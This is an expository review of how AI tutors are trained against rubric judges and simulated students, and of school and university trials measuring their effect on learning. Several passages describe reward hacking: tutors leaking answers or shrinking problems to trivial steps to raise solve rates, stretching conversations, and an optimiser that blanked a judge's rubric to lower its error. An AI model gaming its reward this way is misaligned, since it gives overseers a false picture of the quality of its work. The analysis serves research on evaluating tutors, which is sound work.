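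Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They give the model the rubric, collect its replies, and measure how probable those replies are with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In their runs with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's score peaked, and over whole runs it correlated with that score at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap can suggest when to stop training, but it measures only how far the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

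To find what the rubric omits, teachers who have not seen it should compare replies from the current tutor and the original without knowing which is which. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz found the repetitive plans that the score had favoured by using ratings from educators who did not know about the index. Teachers can be wrong about what helps students learn, but they can object to problems that nobody thought to put in the rubric. It also helps to show them 20 early and 20 late replies side by side and ask what has changed, as the detection agent did.

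The software around the judge needs checking too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an account of automated systems for reviewing contracts and code, describes an optimiser that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. The optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings in it, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken version. A tutor's training run should treat a missing verdict as a failure and never as an average mark.

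Wahi also recommends canary cases, which no system can legitimately pass. For a tutor, one might be a rubric item that gives credit for referring to the student's diagram, in a conversation where the student drew none. Any credit for that item is a mistake, and a rise in such mistakes during training is a reason to stop and read the replies. Wahi's other safeguard is a set of test cases kept from the optimiser. These stay useful only if the developer uses them sparingly. A developer who picks the best of 40 checkpoints by a second judge's score is also selecting for that judge's errors, so the final comparison needs new conversations and graders who had no part in the choice.

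## Training and testing against simulated students

A rubric score covers only what the tutor writes, so some developers reward the tutor for what a student does next. Training takes thousands of conversations, more than most developers could arrange with real students, so they use a simulated student, which is a second language model that plays the part.

Rewarding a tutor for a simulated student's success addresses a weakness of rubrics, because a reply that earns every mark but leaves the student stuck loses reward. But the simulated student's success is also a proxy for learning, and it is useful only if the simulated student responds to teaching much as real students do. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 tutoring studies in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that 14 used simulated students. They warn that when a simulated student is easy to exploit, training can reward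 the tutor for the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

### Rewarding the student's final answer

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to tutor another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The problems were in mathematics and had a single numerical answer. The student model could solve each of them alone on between 1% and 60% of attempts. Training repeats these steps:

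1. The two models discuss one problem for up to 16 turns. The student opens with an attempted solution in about half of the conversations, and the tutor opens in the rest.
2. The student model reads the whole conversation and writes a full solution to the same problem, eight times. The share of correct answers is the solve rate.
3. A judge model reads the conversation with two sets of instructions, twice with each. One set asks whether the tutor gave away the answer or the key steps. The other asks whether its messages were short and natural and left most of the talking to the student.
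4. The reward is the solve rate, minus a penalty λ if any of the four verdicts is a rejection.
5. The training procedure compares eight conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's words in the better-rewarded ones more likely.

The penalty λ lowers the reward for giving the answer away. Suppose that revealing the answer would raise the solve rate to 100%, while good hints would raise it to 40%. The reward is 1 − λ for revealing and 0.4 for hinting, so revealing gets the higher reward whenever λ is below 0.6. Once λ is above 1, no rejected conversation can get a higher reward than an accepted one, however often the student then gets the problem right.

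The table shows results on 500 new problems. The gain is the solve rate after the conversation minus the student's solve rate alone. The pedagogy score comes from the MathTutorBench reward model, which gives higher scores to replies that resemble an expert teacher's.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution | Pedagogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
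| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Judges' verdict only, no solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With no penalty for giving away the solution, the tutor learned to do so in nine out of ten conversations. The student model solves about a quarter of such problems alone, so a gain of 36 points takes it to roughly 60%. The tutor model solves 66%, which is the most a student could reach by copying its answers.

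With λ at 0.75, the tutor kept about two-thirds of that gain and leaked in 10.6% of conversations. But leakage rose to 18.4% at λ = 1, although a higher penalty should have reduced it. Differences of several points between neighbouring rows may therefore reflect variation between training runs, so these results don't establish that 0.75 is the right setting.

Neither of the last two columns comes from the judge used in training. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a model from another family to check for leakage, and they kept the pedagogy score out of the reward. The fall in leakage is therefore unlikely to be due only to errors by the training judge. LearnLM has the best pedagogy score and the least leakage, but it barely helped the simulated student. It may withhold too much, as the researchers suggest, or the simulated student may be bad at using hints that a person could use.

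Tutors with a low penalty also took shortcuts, such as reducing a problem to a fragment like "2+3=?" and letting the student finish it. Even a conversation that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as good guidance, from the tutor with λ = 0.75, has serious faults. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9. They must have entered 81, so the correct key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor gets the student to work out that 9² is 81, then gives away a wrong answer by saying that the result should have been 81. It adds that "we're not giving the answer away" and asks for the answer. When the student says 81, the tutor praises it for working this out alone. Neither set of judging instructions includes a check of the tutor's mathematics, so the solve rate is the only protection against this kind of error.

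The solve rate also isn't a direct measure of learning. The student model answers the question it has just discussed with the transcript still in its context, so the result is more like performance during practice than on an unaided test. The conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model retains nothing once the transcript is removed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would take a delayed test of transfer. They also trained the tutor with only one student model, which may not reflect the variety of real learners, and did not test it with real students.

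### Rewarding the next answer

A developer can avoid running whole conversations by predicting the student's next reply. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected four candidate replies for each point in a conversation, one from a human tutor and three from language models. They scored each candidate as

score = w × predicted chance that the student's next answer is correct + (1 − w) × rubric score.

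A separate model made the prediction, and GPT-4o graded the reply on a rubric covering accuracy, progress, hints, encouragement and withholding the answer. The researchers set w to 0.5 and used these scores for preference training of Llama 3.1 8B.

The trained tutor's replies had an average predicted chance of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its rubric score was 9.37 out of 10, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. Both measures come from the models that supplied the training scores. The conversations came from MathDial, in which people play the tutors and GPT-3.5 plays the students, so even the recorded next answers were simulated.

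Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tutor raised the predicted chance of a correct answer mainly by setting smaller tasks. In one conversation, a student was working out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half-dozen. GPT-4o explained the profit on a half-dozen and asked for the total. The trained tutor asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" Both replies scored 10 for pedagogy, but the predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 after the trained tutor's.

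Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, and many of the trained tutor's questions required more than arithmetic. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the step contains the idea the student lacks. The student who wrote 3(x + 4) as 3x + 4 would very probably answer "What is 3 × 4?" correctly, but may still not see why the 3 multiplies the 4.

As an outside check, two university students compared replies at 50 points in ten conversations. On average, they ranked the trained tutor's replies as the most likely to lead to a correct answer and gave them the highest rubric scores, and both differences were statistically significant. But the two students hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.06 between their rankings and 0.15 between their rubric scores. This is weak evidence even about how people judge the replies, and Scarlatos and colleagues call for tests with real students.

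### Checks by teachers and chess players

Two systems from 2026 have stronger outside checks. In *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated student supplies the other half of the conversation but isn't itself tested. A judge then scores the tutor on eight qualities (accuracy, not leaking the answer, completeness, cognitive load, Socratic guidance, metacognition, adaptivity and emotional support), and an incomplete conversation scores zero.

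The simulated student keeps a record of which pieces of knowledge it has mastered, updates the record after each turn, and has settings for traits such as perseverance and attention. This is more elaborate than prompting a model to act like a pupil, but the tutor still learned an unwanted way to score well, which was to prolong the conversation. Conversations grew from an average of 6.8 rounds to 16.7 when reinforcement learning was introduced, and the researchers had to penalize length to bring the average back down to 6.9.

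Gemini-3.1-Pro, a judge not used in training, gave the original model an average score of 69.1 and the trained model, PEARL, 84.2. Experienced teachers also compared whole conversations without knowing which tutor had produced them. They preferred PEARL to the original model in 66% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, neither of which had this training, to PEARL.

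Chang and colleagues also tested the tutor with two simulated students from other projects, and its score still rose by 11.0 and 14.9 points. This makes it less likely that the tutor had only learned the quirks of one simulated student. However, the training judge apparently scored this test too, because the figures for PEARL's own simulated student are identical to those from that judge, so the check is not fully independent.

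*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built simulated students from real students' records in chess, English writing and mathematics, and used the chess version to train a tutor. Each round starts with a real player's bad move. The tutor writes guidance, the simulated player chooses a new move, and a chess engine measures how much better it is than the original. The tutor's reward is this improvement multiplied by two scores, one for following the intended teaching style and one for describing the board correctly.

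Eight competitive players compared the tutor's guidance with guidance from the same tutor before reinforcement learning and from a tutor trained using GPT-5.4 as the simulated player. They made 74 assessments of each version without knowing which one had produced the guidance.

| Tutor | No misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
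| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim reward | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Yang and colleagues credit these gains to the trained simulated student, because its internal representations also made the two extra scores possible. But the GPT-5.4 version had neither score. One directly penalises factual errors about the board and the other rewards a teaching style, and both are close to what the first and last columns measure. The whole reward worked better, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from a more realistic student. The middle column is less closely tied to the extra scores, and its advantage over GPT-5.4 was only 0.23 points. No player studied with any of the tutors, so we don't know whether the better-rated guidance improves anyone's chess.

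### Too much knowledge and the wrong mistakes

How well these results apply to real students depends on how closely the simulated ones resemble them. The most obvious difference is that a language model usually knows the material. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 3,339 utterances by simulated primary-school pupils in 130 conversations with human teachers. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew and misunderstood. In subtraction, 66.9% of the departures from the profile were cases where the pupil showed knowledge beyond it, compared with 55.4% in a science task and 36.5% in addition. The study included only conversations in which a person had already found a departure, so these percentages do not describe simulated pupils in general.

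They then recreated some moments when a simulated pupil had shown too much knowledge. With GPT-5.3-chat simulating the subtraction pupil, the fault recurred in 61.7% of cases when the teacher's question was asked alone and in 88.3% when it followed the original conversation. A developer who tests a simulated student only on isolated questions could therefore underestimate the problem. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason didn't help, and in full conversations it made the fault slightly more common.

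Simulated students often make different mistakes from real students. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real online conversations between mathematics tutors and middle-school students, stopped them before a student's turn, and had models write that turn. One method used GPT-4.1 with a prompt adapted from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave their simulated student. When the real student had made an error, this simulated student made the same one only 2.2% of the time. Models fine-tuned on real conversations did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even with a prompt that summarized how the real student went on to behave, the rate was only 19%.

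Nobody could score 100% on this test, since a student might make a different mistake on another day. A simulated student could still be useful if it made the right kinds of mistake at the right rate, even if it didn't match each one. But the prompted models also gave too many correct answers overall. They wrote more formally and at greater length than real students, who averaged about four words a turn. One prompted model averaged eleven.

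### Students who improve whatever the tutor says

Unrealistic responses to help matter more for training, because the reward depends directly on them. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) gave simulated students a wrong answer to defend and then one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different but plausible misconception, and generic feedback only pointed out that the answer was wrong. The table shows how often three of the seven models they tested then answered arithmetic problems correctly.

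| Simulated student | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% |

Do and colleagues summarise each row as the targeted rate minus the average of the other two. A student who corrected the answer only after targeted feedback would score 1, and one who ignored the content of the feedback would score 0. Llama-3.1-8B, the student model in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' training, scores about 0.09. The models seem to respond to any sign of disapproval by solving the problem again with their own knowledge.

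Training with such a student does little to reward a tutor for diagnosing misconceptions. With Llama-3.1-8B, addressing the right misconception instead of a wrong one raises the solve rate by 5 points. A solve rate estimated from eight answers has a standard error of about 16 points. Over thousands of training conversations, a tutor could still learn from a 5-point advantage, but a shortcut such as asking a smaller question may raise the solve rate more and is easier to find.

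The experiment is harsher on the models than it looks. Do and colleagues didn't tell them which misconception lay behind the wrong answer, so they had to infer the misconception they were meant to simulate. The ideal score of 1 is also an assumption. A real student who hears only "that's not right" sometimes rereads the work and finds the mistake, and the study didn't include real students, so it can't measure how often this happens. Fine-tuning raised the score by as much as 0.56, but the training examples came from another language model that had followed the same ideal.

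*StudentSim* has a related weakness. It measures "guidance responsiveness" by how often the simulated student reaches the correct answer after guidance. Yang and colleagues' simulated student did this in 91% of chess cases, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. But the measure doesn't use what the real player did after similar guidance, so a simulated player who found the best move after every hint, good or bad, would score 100%.

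### Predicting a student instead of playing one

*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem of excess knowledge by having the model predict what a particular student will do next, rather than act as a weak student, which would require it to suppress what it knows. The model summarises the student's earlier work, predicts what the student can manage and where an error will occur, and then writes a reply within limits set by that prediction.

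On questions from a Brazilian school-leaving exam, the weakest third of real students got 22% right. Models playing those students got 78% to 83%, while the students simulated by HACHIMI-II got 15%. Across three sets of exam and practice questions, HACHIMI-II's gap between the real and simulated distributions of student accuracy was 2.4 to 8.4 times smaller than the best alternative's.

HACHIMI-II also reproduced more real mistakes in tutoring conversations. In one, a tutor asks the student to multiply out 3(n − 4), and the real student replies 3n − 4, the same kind of mistake as in the bracket problem. Four role-playing methods gave the correct 3n − 12, but HACHIMI-II gave 3n − 4. On two sets of conversations, it reproduced 31.5% and 56.5% of real errors, 1.8 and 5.1 times the rate of the best alternative. These figures aren't comparable with the 2.2% above, because here an error counts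 as reproduced if it has the same type, place and cause, even if the wrong answer is different.

In reaching the second figure, HACHIMI-II often made mistakes where the real student had not. The scores that Jiang and colleagues report imply that only about a quarter of its errors on that set matched a real one. Overall agreement is a poor test of a simulated student because most real turns contain no error, so a simulated student who is too competent can still agree with them very well. When Jiang and colleagues removed the step that predicts the student's state, agreement with real students on whether a turn was correct rose on one set of conversations, while the share of real errors reproduced fell to 9.9%.

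HACHIMI-II predicts each turn from the real conversation up to that point. Jiang and colleagues haven't tested it over a whole conversation in which the history is built from its own earlier replies, as it would be when training a tutor. They also haven't used it to train a tutor or compare two tutors. A student model can predict a student's next mistake under the tutoring that took place and still be wrong about how different tutoring would have affected the student.

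### What a simulated student can establish

Simulated students are most reliable for finding faults in a tutor. If a tutor gives up the answer after a simulated student asks for it five times, marks a correct alternative method as wrong, or never ends the conversation, that is a fault however unrealistic the student is. Finding no faults is weaker evidence that the tutor has none, since real students will say things that the simulated ones did not.

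Simulated students can also show that a particular student model gives more correct answers with one version of a tutor than with another. Repeating the comparison with other student models helps rule out the quirks of a single model, but not faults that the models share. For example, all seven models that Do and colleagues tested corrected themselves almost regardless of the feedback. These comparisons don't support a claim that people will learn more.

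The most important test for that purpose is whether the simulated student responds to a change in tutoring as real students do. Suppose a developer randomly gives students with the bracket mistake one of two hints. Hint A points to the faulty line, and hint B is to put x = 23/3 back into the original equation. The developer then gives the same hints to two simulated students. The figures are invented.

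| | Correct after hint A | Correct after hint B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| First simulated student | 53% | 52% | 1 point |
| Second simulated student | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

For training a tutor, a simulated student's accuracy about the difference between the hints matters more than its accuracy about students' overall level. The first simulated student has exactly the right average and would look realistic in most of the tests above, but it is useless for choosing between the hints. The second is far too able, but a tutor trained with it would still learn to prefer the hint that works better.

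One pair of hints is weak evidence because a simulated student could pick the better hint by guessing. With 20 pairs, guessing would produce 15 or more correct choices only about 2% of the time, so 15 would be reasonable evidence if the trials with real students were large enough to identify the better hint in each pair. The pairs should include the kinds of reply the tutor gives after training, because those are the replies that exploit the simulated student's weaknesses. To support a claim about learning, the outcome has to be a later test that students take without help. None of the papers on PEARL, StudentSim or HACHIMI-II reports a test of this kind.

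## What trials with students have shown

Researchers have tested AI tutors on real students, including in several large trials in schools and universities. None of these trials compares a tutor with a version of the same tutor trained on a rubric. But some vary a behaviour that rubrics reward, such as withholding the answer, and others show how much a tutor helps when students are free to ignore it.

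### How few studies measure learning

Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 tutoring studies in their October 2026 audit by the strongest claim about students that each one supports.

| Level | What the study provides evidence of | Studies that stop here | Studies that get at least this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component or a reply works as intended | 12 | 88 |
| E2 | The teaching is good, according to experts, a rubric or a judge | 49 | 76 |
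| E3 | Something changes afterwards in the task or the conversation | 17 | 27 |
| E4 | Real students learn, on a measure of learning | 9 | 10 |
| E5 | Students can transfer what they learned, or still know it after a delay | 1 | 1 |

A rubric score is E2 evidence, however high it is, and more than half of the studies go no further. Only 10 of the 76 studies measured human learning, but many of the others did not set out to. They built a simulated student, a judge or a model of what a student knows. Adak and colleagues also report that these 10 were among 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy, and among 34 that reported any later outcome for the student or the task. Of those 34, only one tested transfer or retention.

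The levels rank claims regardless of the quality of the research, so a careful study of replies can be better work than a badly run trial. A study can also measure learning and find no benefit. For example, students found the tutor Ruffle&Riley more engaging than reading, but it gave them no significant short-term advantage.

A broader search, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026), found 52 papers published up to June 2026 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Students were the users in 42 of them. The total is much higher than 10 partly because the search covered essay writing with ChatGPT, automated feedback and well-being apps as well as tutors. It includes most of the trials described below, but not the Khanmigo and Maryland trials, which came out after the cut-off.

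### Withholding the answer

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial of a tutor that withholds answers. About 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a later simulation of the trial, the researchers randomised about 50 classrooms rather than individual students. Some classes used GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chatbot. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but withheld answers and drew on guidance from teachers. A control group had no AI.

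Both chatbots raised scores during practice. On the exam, which students took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, which had practised without AI. The GPT Tutor group largely avoided this harm but did no better than the control group.

A developer who had only the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots worked. A rubric with the item "does not reveal the answer" would have ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, as the exam did, but it would not have shown that students who used GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than students who practiced as usual. The trial also tested prompting rather than training, and it can't show that withholding the answer made the difference, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' guidance.

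A more recent experiment had the opposite result. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 US college students feedback from GPT-5 on tasks about designing multimedia. One group received the correct answer and an explanation straight away. The other received encouragement, then prompts and hints, and only later the answer. Students who were given the answer straight away scored higher on the post-test. Those who were given it later felt more encouraged and more independent, put in more mental effort and resubmitted their work more often.

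Nobody graded the two kinds of feedback on a rubric, but the staged version would probably score higher on most of the rubrics described earlier, since it encourages the student, gives hints and holds back the answer. If so, students learned less from the feedback that would have scored higher. The result might have been different with a longer delay before the test, because help that makes practice easier often looks best when students are tested soon afterwards.

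Walker and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the content of the help. Teachers supplied the guidance in GPT Tutor, while GPT-5 generated its own hints. Another possible explanation is whether the student had already tried the exercise. GPT Base could do an exercise for a student who had written nothing, whereas students in the later experiment got the answer as feedback on their own work. The usual rubric item penalises a full explanation whether it comes before or after an attempt. For the student who wrote 3(x + 4) as 3x + 4, a full explanation beforehand would have replaced the attempt, but one afterwards may be good teaching.

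A third trial added signs of good teaching without changing the content. Fütterer and colleagues (2026) gave 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 either standard ChatGPT or a chatbot with extra prompts that gave reasons the material was useful or suggested learning strategies. Walker and colleagues report that neither kind of prompt significantly improved pupils' knowledge, effort or interest, and that the strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant. A judge could easily spot such prompts and give credit for them.

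### Tutors built for teaching

The largest effect comes from a trial at Harvard in the autumn of 2023. Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students learn one topic in class and another from an AI tutor built for the course on research-based teaching principles. Half the students used the tutor in the first week and half in the second, so each student served as their own comparison. The class was a demanding benchmark because it used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture.

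*A Harvard AI tutor beat the live class* (2026), a summary of the study, reports median post-test scores of 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 with the class, an effect of between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations. Students also spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class.

An advantage that large is hard to dismiss, but its cause is hard to tell. The students who used the tutor also worked alone, at their own pace and outside the classroom. Showing that the teaching principles caused the gain would require a third group that used the same model without them. Students took the test right after the lesson, so it did not measure retention. KQED also cautions that results from Harvard students in one introductory course may not apply widely.

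Only one of the five main trials used a model that its developer had trained to teach. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports this trial, which Google's LearnLM Team ran with Eedi, a mathematics platform, and 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. The model, LearnLM, was a fine-tuned version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its prompt included an instruction to ask Socratic questions (which lead students to find their own mistakes) and a description of the misconception behind each pupil's error.

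The trial lasted seven weeks. Whenever a pupil got the first question of a short unit wrong, Eedi offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a written hint and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, Eedi randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervisor could approve, edit or replace each message before the pupil saw it.

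| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row measures performance, since pupils had just discussed that question. The last row is closer to learning, because it covers a new topic and pupils answered before they could get help with it. Most, but not all, of the advantage of a chat over a written hint had disappeared by then. It fell from 28 percentage points in the first row to 10 in the last for supervised LearnLM, and from 26 points to less than 5 for a human tutor.

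Pupils did 5.5 points better on the next topic after a chat with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the interval includes zero. Walker and colleagues describe it in a table as "superior knowledge transfer", which is a stronger claim than the interval supports.

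The trial doesn't show what the fine-tuning contributed, because no group chatted with ordinary Gemini. Pupils also never chatted with LearnLM unsupervised. The supervisors approved 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors. Of the 926 drafts they changed, 44.3% (about 410, or one in nine of all drafts) needed a different pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor described a pupil whose attitude was "Can I go now?" while LearnLM was still exploring why an answer was right.

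Many rubrics reward tutors for asking students to explain their answers, and most of the models in *TutorMoments* did this far more often than human tutors once their prompt described the scoring. In the LearnLM trial, experienced teachers removed some of the model's requests for explanations before pupils saw them. The good results therefore come from LearnLM with those questions removed, and it is unknown whether pupils would have learned less if they had stayed in.

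LearnLM 2.0 Flash, apparently a close relative of the model in this trial, barely helped the simulated student in tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. Supervision and the information about misconceptions may partly explain why the model in this trial helped real pupils more, but the difference also fits the suspicion that the simulated student was bad at using hints.

Google and Fab AI (2026) ran a larger trial of a teaching-oriented tutor in ordinary lessons, as Walker and colleagues report. For eight weeks, teachers of 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their mathematics lessons. The pupils worked in pairs towards objectives their teacher set, and also had class discussions. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with standard lessons. But the lessons with the tutor differed from standard ones in much more than the chatbot's replies,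 so this is again evidence about the lessons as a whole.

### Tutors that students rarely use

In most of these trials, students talked to the tutor because the lesson or the platform required it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied a tutor that was optional. Their trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. On every problem, students could click once to open Khanmigo, the platform's AI tutor, which asked guiding questions and withheld answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which included practice software without an AI tutor.

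The outcome measure was the district's regular benchmark test, which was much less closely tied to the tutoring than a quiz after a lesson would be. Assignment to the programme raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. These figures count every assigned student, including those who left the remedial sessions as they improved. The estimated effect was 0.14 for a student who took part throughout the second year.

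Oreopoulos and Low doubt that Khanmigo produced these gains. Students in the programme did about 30 more minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, and earlier estimates of what such practice achieves without an AI tutor predict gains of a similar size. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so they can't rule out some contribution from the tutor. Records from the second year suggest that it was small:

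- 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once.
- The median student messaged it on a third of the days they practised.
- The median student messaged it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.
- 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were one- or two-word answers, or clicks on suggested prompts.

Low use limits how much students can gain from a tutor trained on a rubric. Suppose better replies would be worth an extra 0.10 standard deviations a year to a student who consulted the tutor in every session in which they made a mistake. If the benefit is proportional to use, a student who consults it in 17% of those sessions gains 0.017, so even a large improvement in teaching would be almost impossible to detect in test scores. Khan Academy's leaders likewise called Khanmigo "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026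 they redesigned the platform so that the tutor starts automatically.

A second trial in the same district isolates the tutor's effect better, because students practised on the same kind of platform with or without it. The trial, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), included 6,997 students. When a student made a mistake, the tutor worked through it with them, while students without the tutor could only read a worked solution. The researchers also required some students, chosen at random, to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

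The tutor improved students' accuracy on the next question, but it slowed them down, so they completed fewer questions. On a test a week later, it made no significant difference overall. Among students who had to get three questions in a row right, FutureEd reports a gain of about three percentage points on material similar to what they had practised, and none on harder problems. Oreopoulos and colleagues call that gain marginally significant. The lost practice is relevant because in StudentBench, students who got more practice problems right also tended to gain more.

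More use doesn't guarantee more learning. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two trials of an AI literacy tutor with primary-school pupils who had dedicated time for it. Nearly half of the pupils left to use the tutor alone never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low report that adding an adult to keep pupils engaged, rather than teach them, increased use but did not raise achievement.

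### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

One large trial appears to show harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomised within each group which instructors would add an AI assistant to their courses. Fifteen instructors added the assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university planned to offer it to all 40,000 students afterwards.

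*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a working paper, reports that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all the courses, they were 0.29 lower, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The abstract on the paper's official page gives only the 0.37 figure. Participation in online course activities, such as quizzes, discussions and assignment submissions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

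Liu and colleagues suggest the assistant may have displaced other course work. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than their classmates to say they asked instructors fewer questions about the course.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant. About 40% of those students used it for only one session, and most of the use was in one or two science courses. If the assistant lowered only its users' grades, an average loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all students with access would mean an average loss of about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29/0.15) per user, which is too large to believe for a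 tool that many of them tried once. Bartanen therefore argues that the results lack face validity.

There are two other explanations. Access to the assistant might have affected even students who never opened it, for example by changing how their instructors taught. Or the two groups of instructors might have differed by chance. Instructors decide how strictly to grade and how many online activities to set, and with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders or a few courses with little online work could change the averages a lot. Having 2,379 students doesn't solve this, because students with the same instructor share the same grading. A chance difference between instructors seems at least as likely as real harm.

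Final grades are also a poor measure of learning here, since they can combine unaided exams with homework and participation. The assistant rarely acted as a tutor, because it gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had it set to guide students instead at the end of the term. The trial is therefore evidence about access to a course chatbot, and has almost no bearing on training a tutor to teach by a rubric. It may be most useful for suggesting that using a tutor can lead students to ask instructors fewer questions and do less other course work, which a record of the tutor's conversations would not show.

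Barshay contrasts this trial with the same lead researcher's study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor rolled out to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. The study did not randomise students, so the difference may reflect keener students using the tutor more. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, which is high for educational software. The lead researcher thinks it helped that students could talk aloud to an avatar of their teacher. Teachers also chose the problems.

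### Teaching design and student effort

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible because the trials counted different groups of students. In the Harvard trial, the Eedi chats and StudentBench, students had sessions with the tutor as part of the study. In Tennessee and Maryland, the researchers counted everyone who had access, whether or not they used it. A tutor can teach well and still make little difference to a school, because most students don't start a conversation with it. Oreopoulos and Low make this point about the earlier trials, whose results apply once a student is working with the tutor.

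How much teaching-oriented design helps when students do engage is less clear. The clearest successes, at Harvard and in Sierra Leone, came from trials that compared a tutor with a class. Trials that compare chatbots differing mainly in their style of help have conflicting results. Withholding answers led to better results in Türkiye but worse results in the experiment with GPT-5 feedback, and extra prompts made no difference in Germany. In another trial in Walker and colleagues' review, by Blasco and Charisi (2025), high-school students did better when a chatbot showed its reasoning step by step than when it gave only the solution. These comparisons come closest to testing what rubric training would change, and they provide no basis for assuming that a tutor with more of the approved behaviours will teach better.

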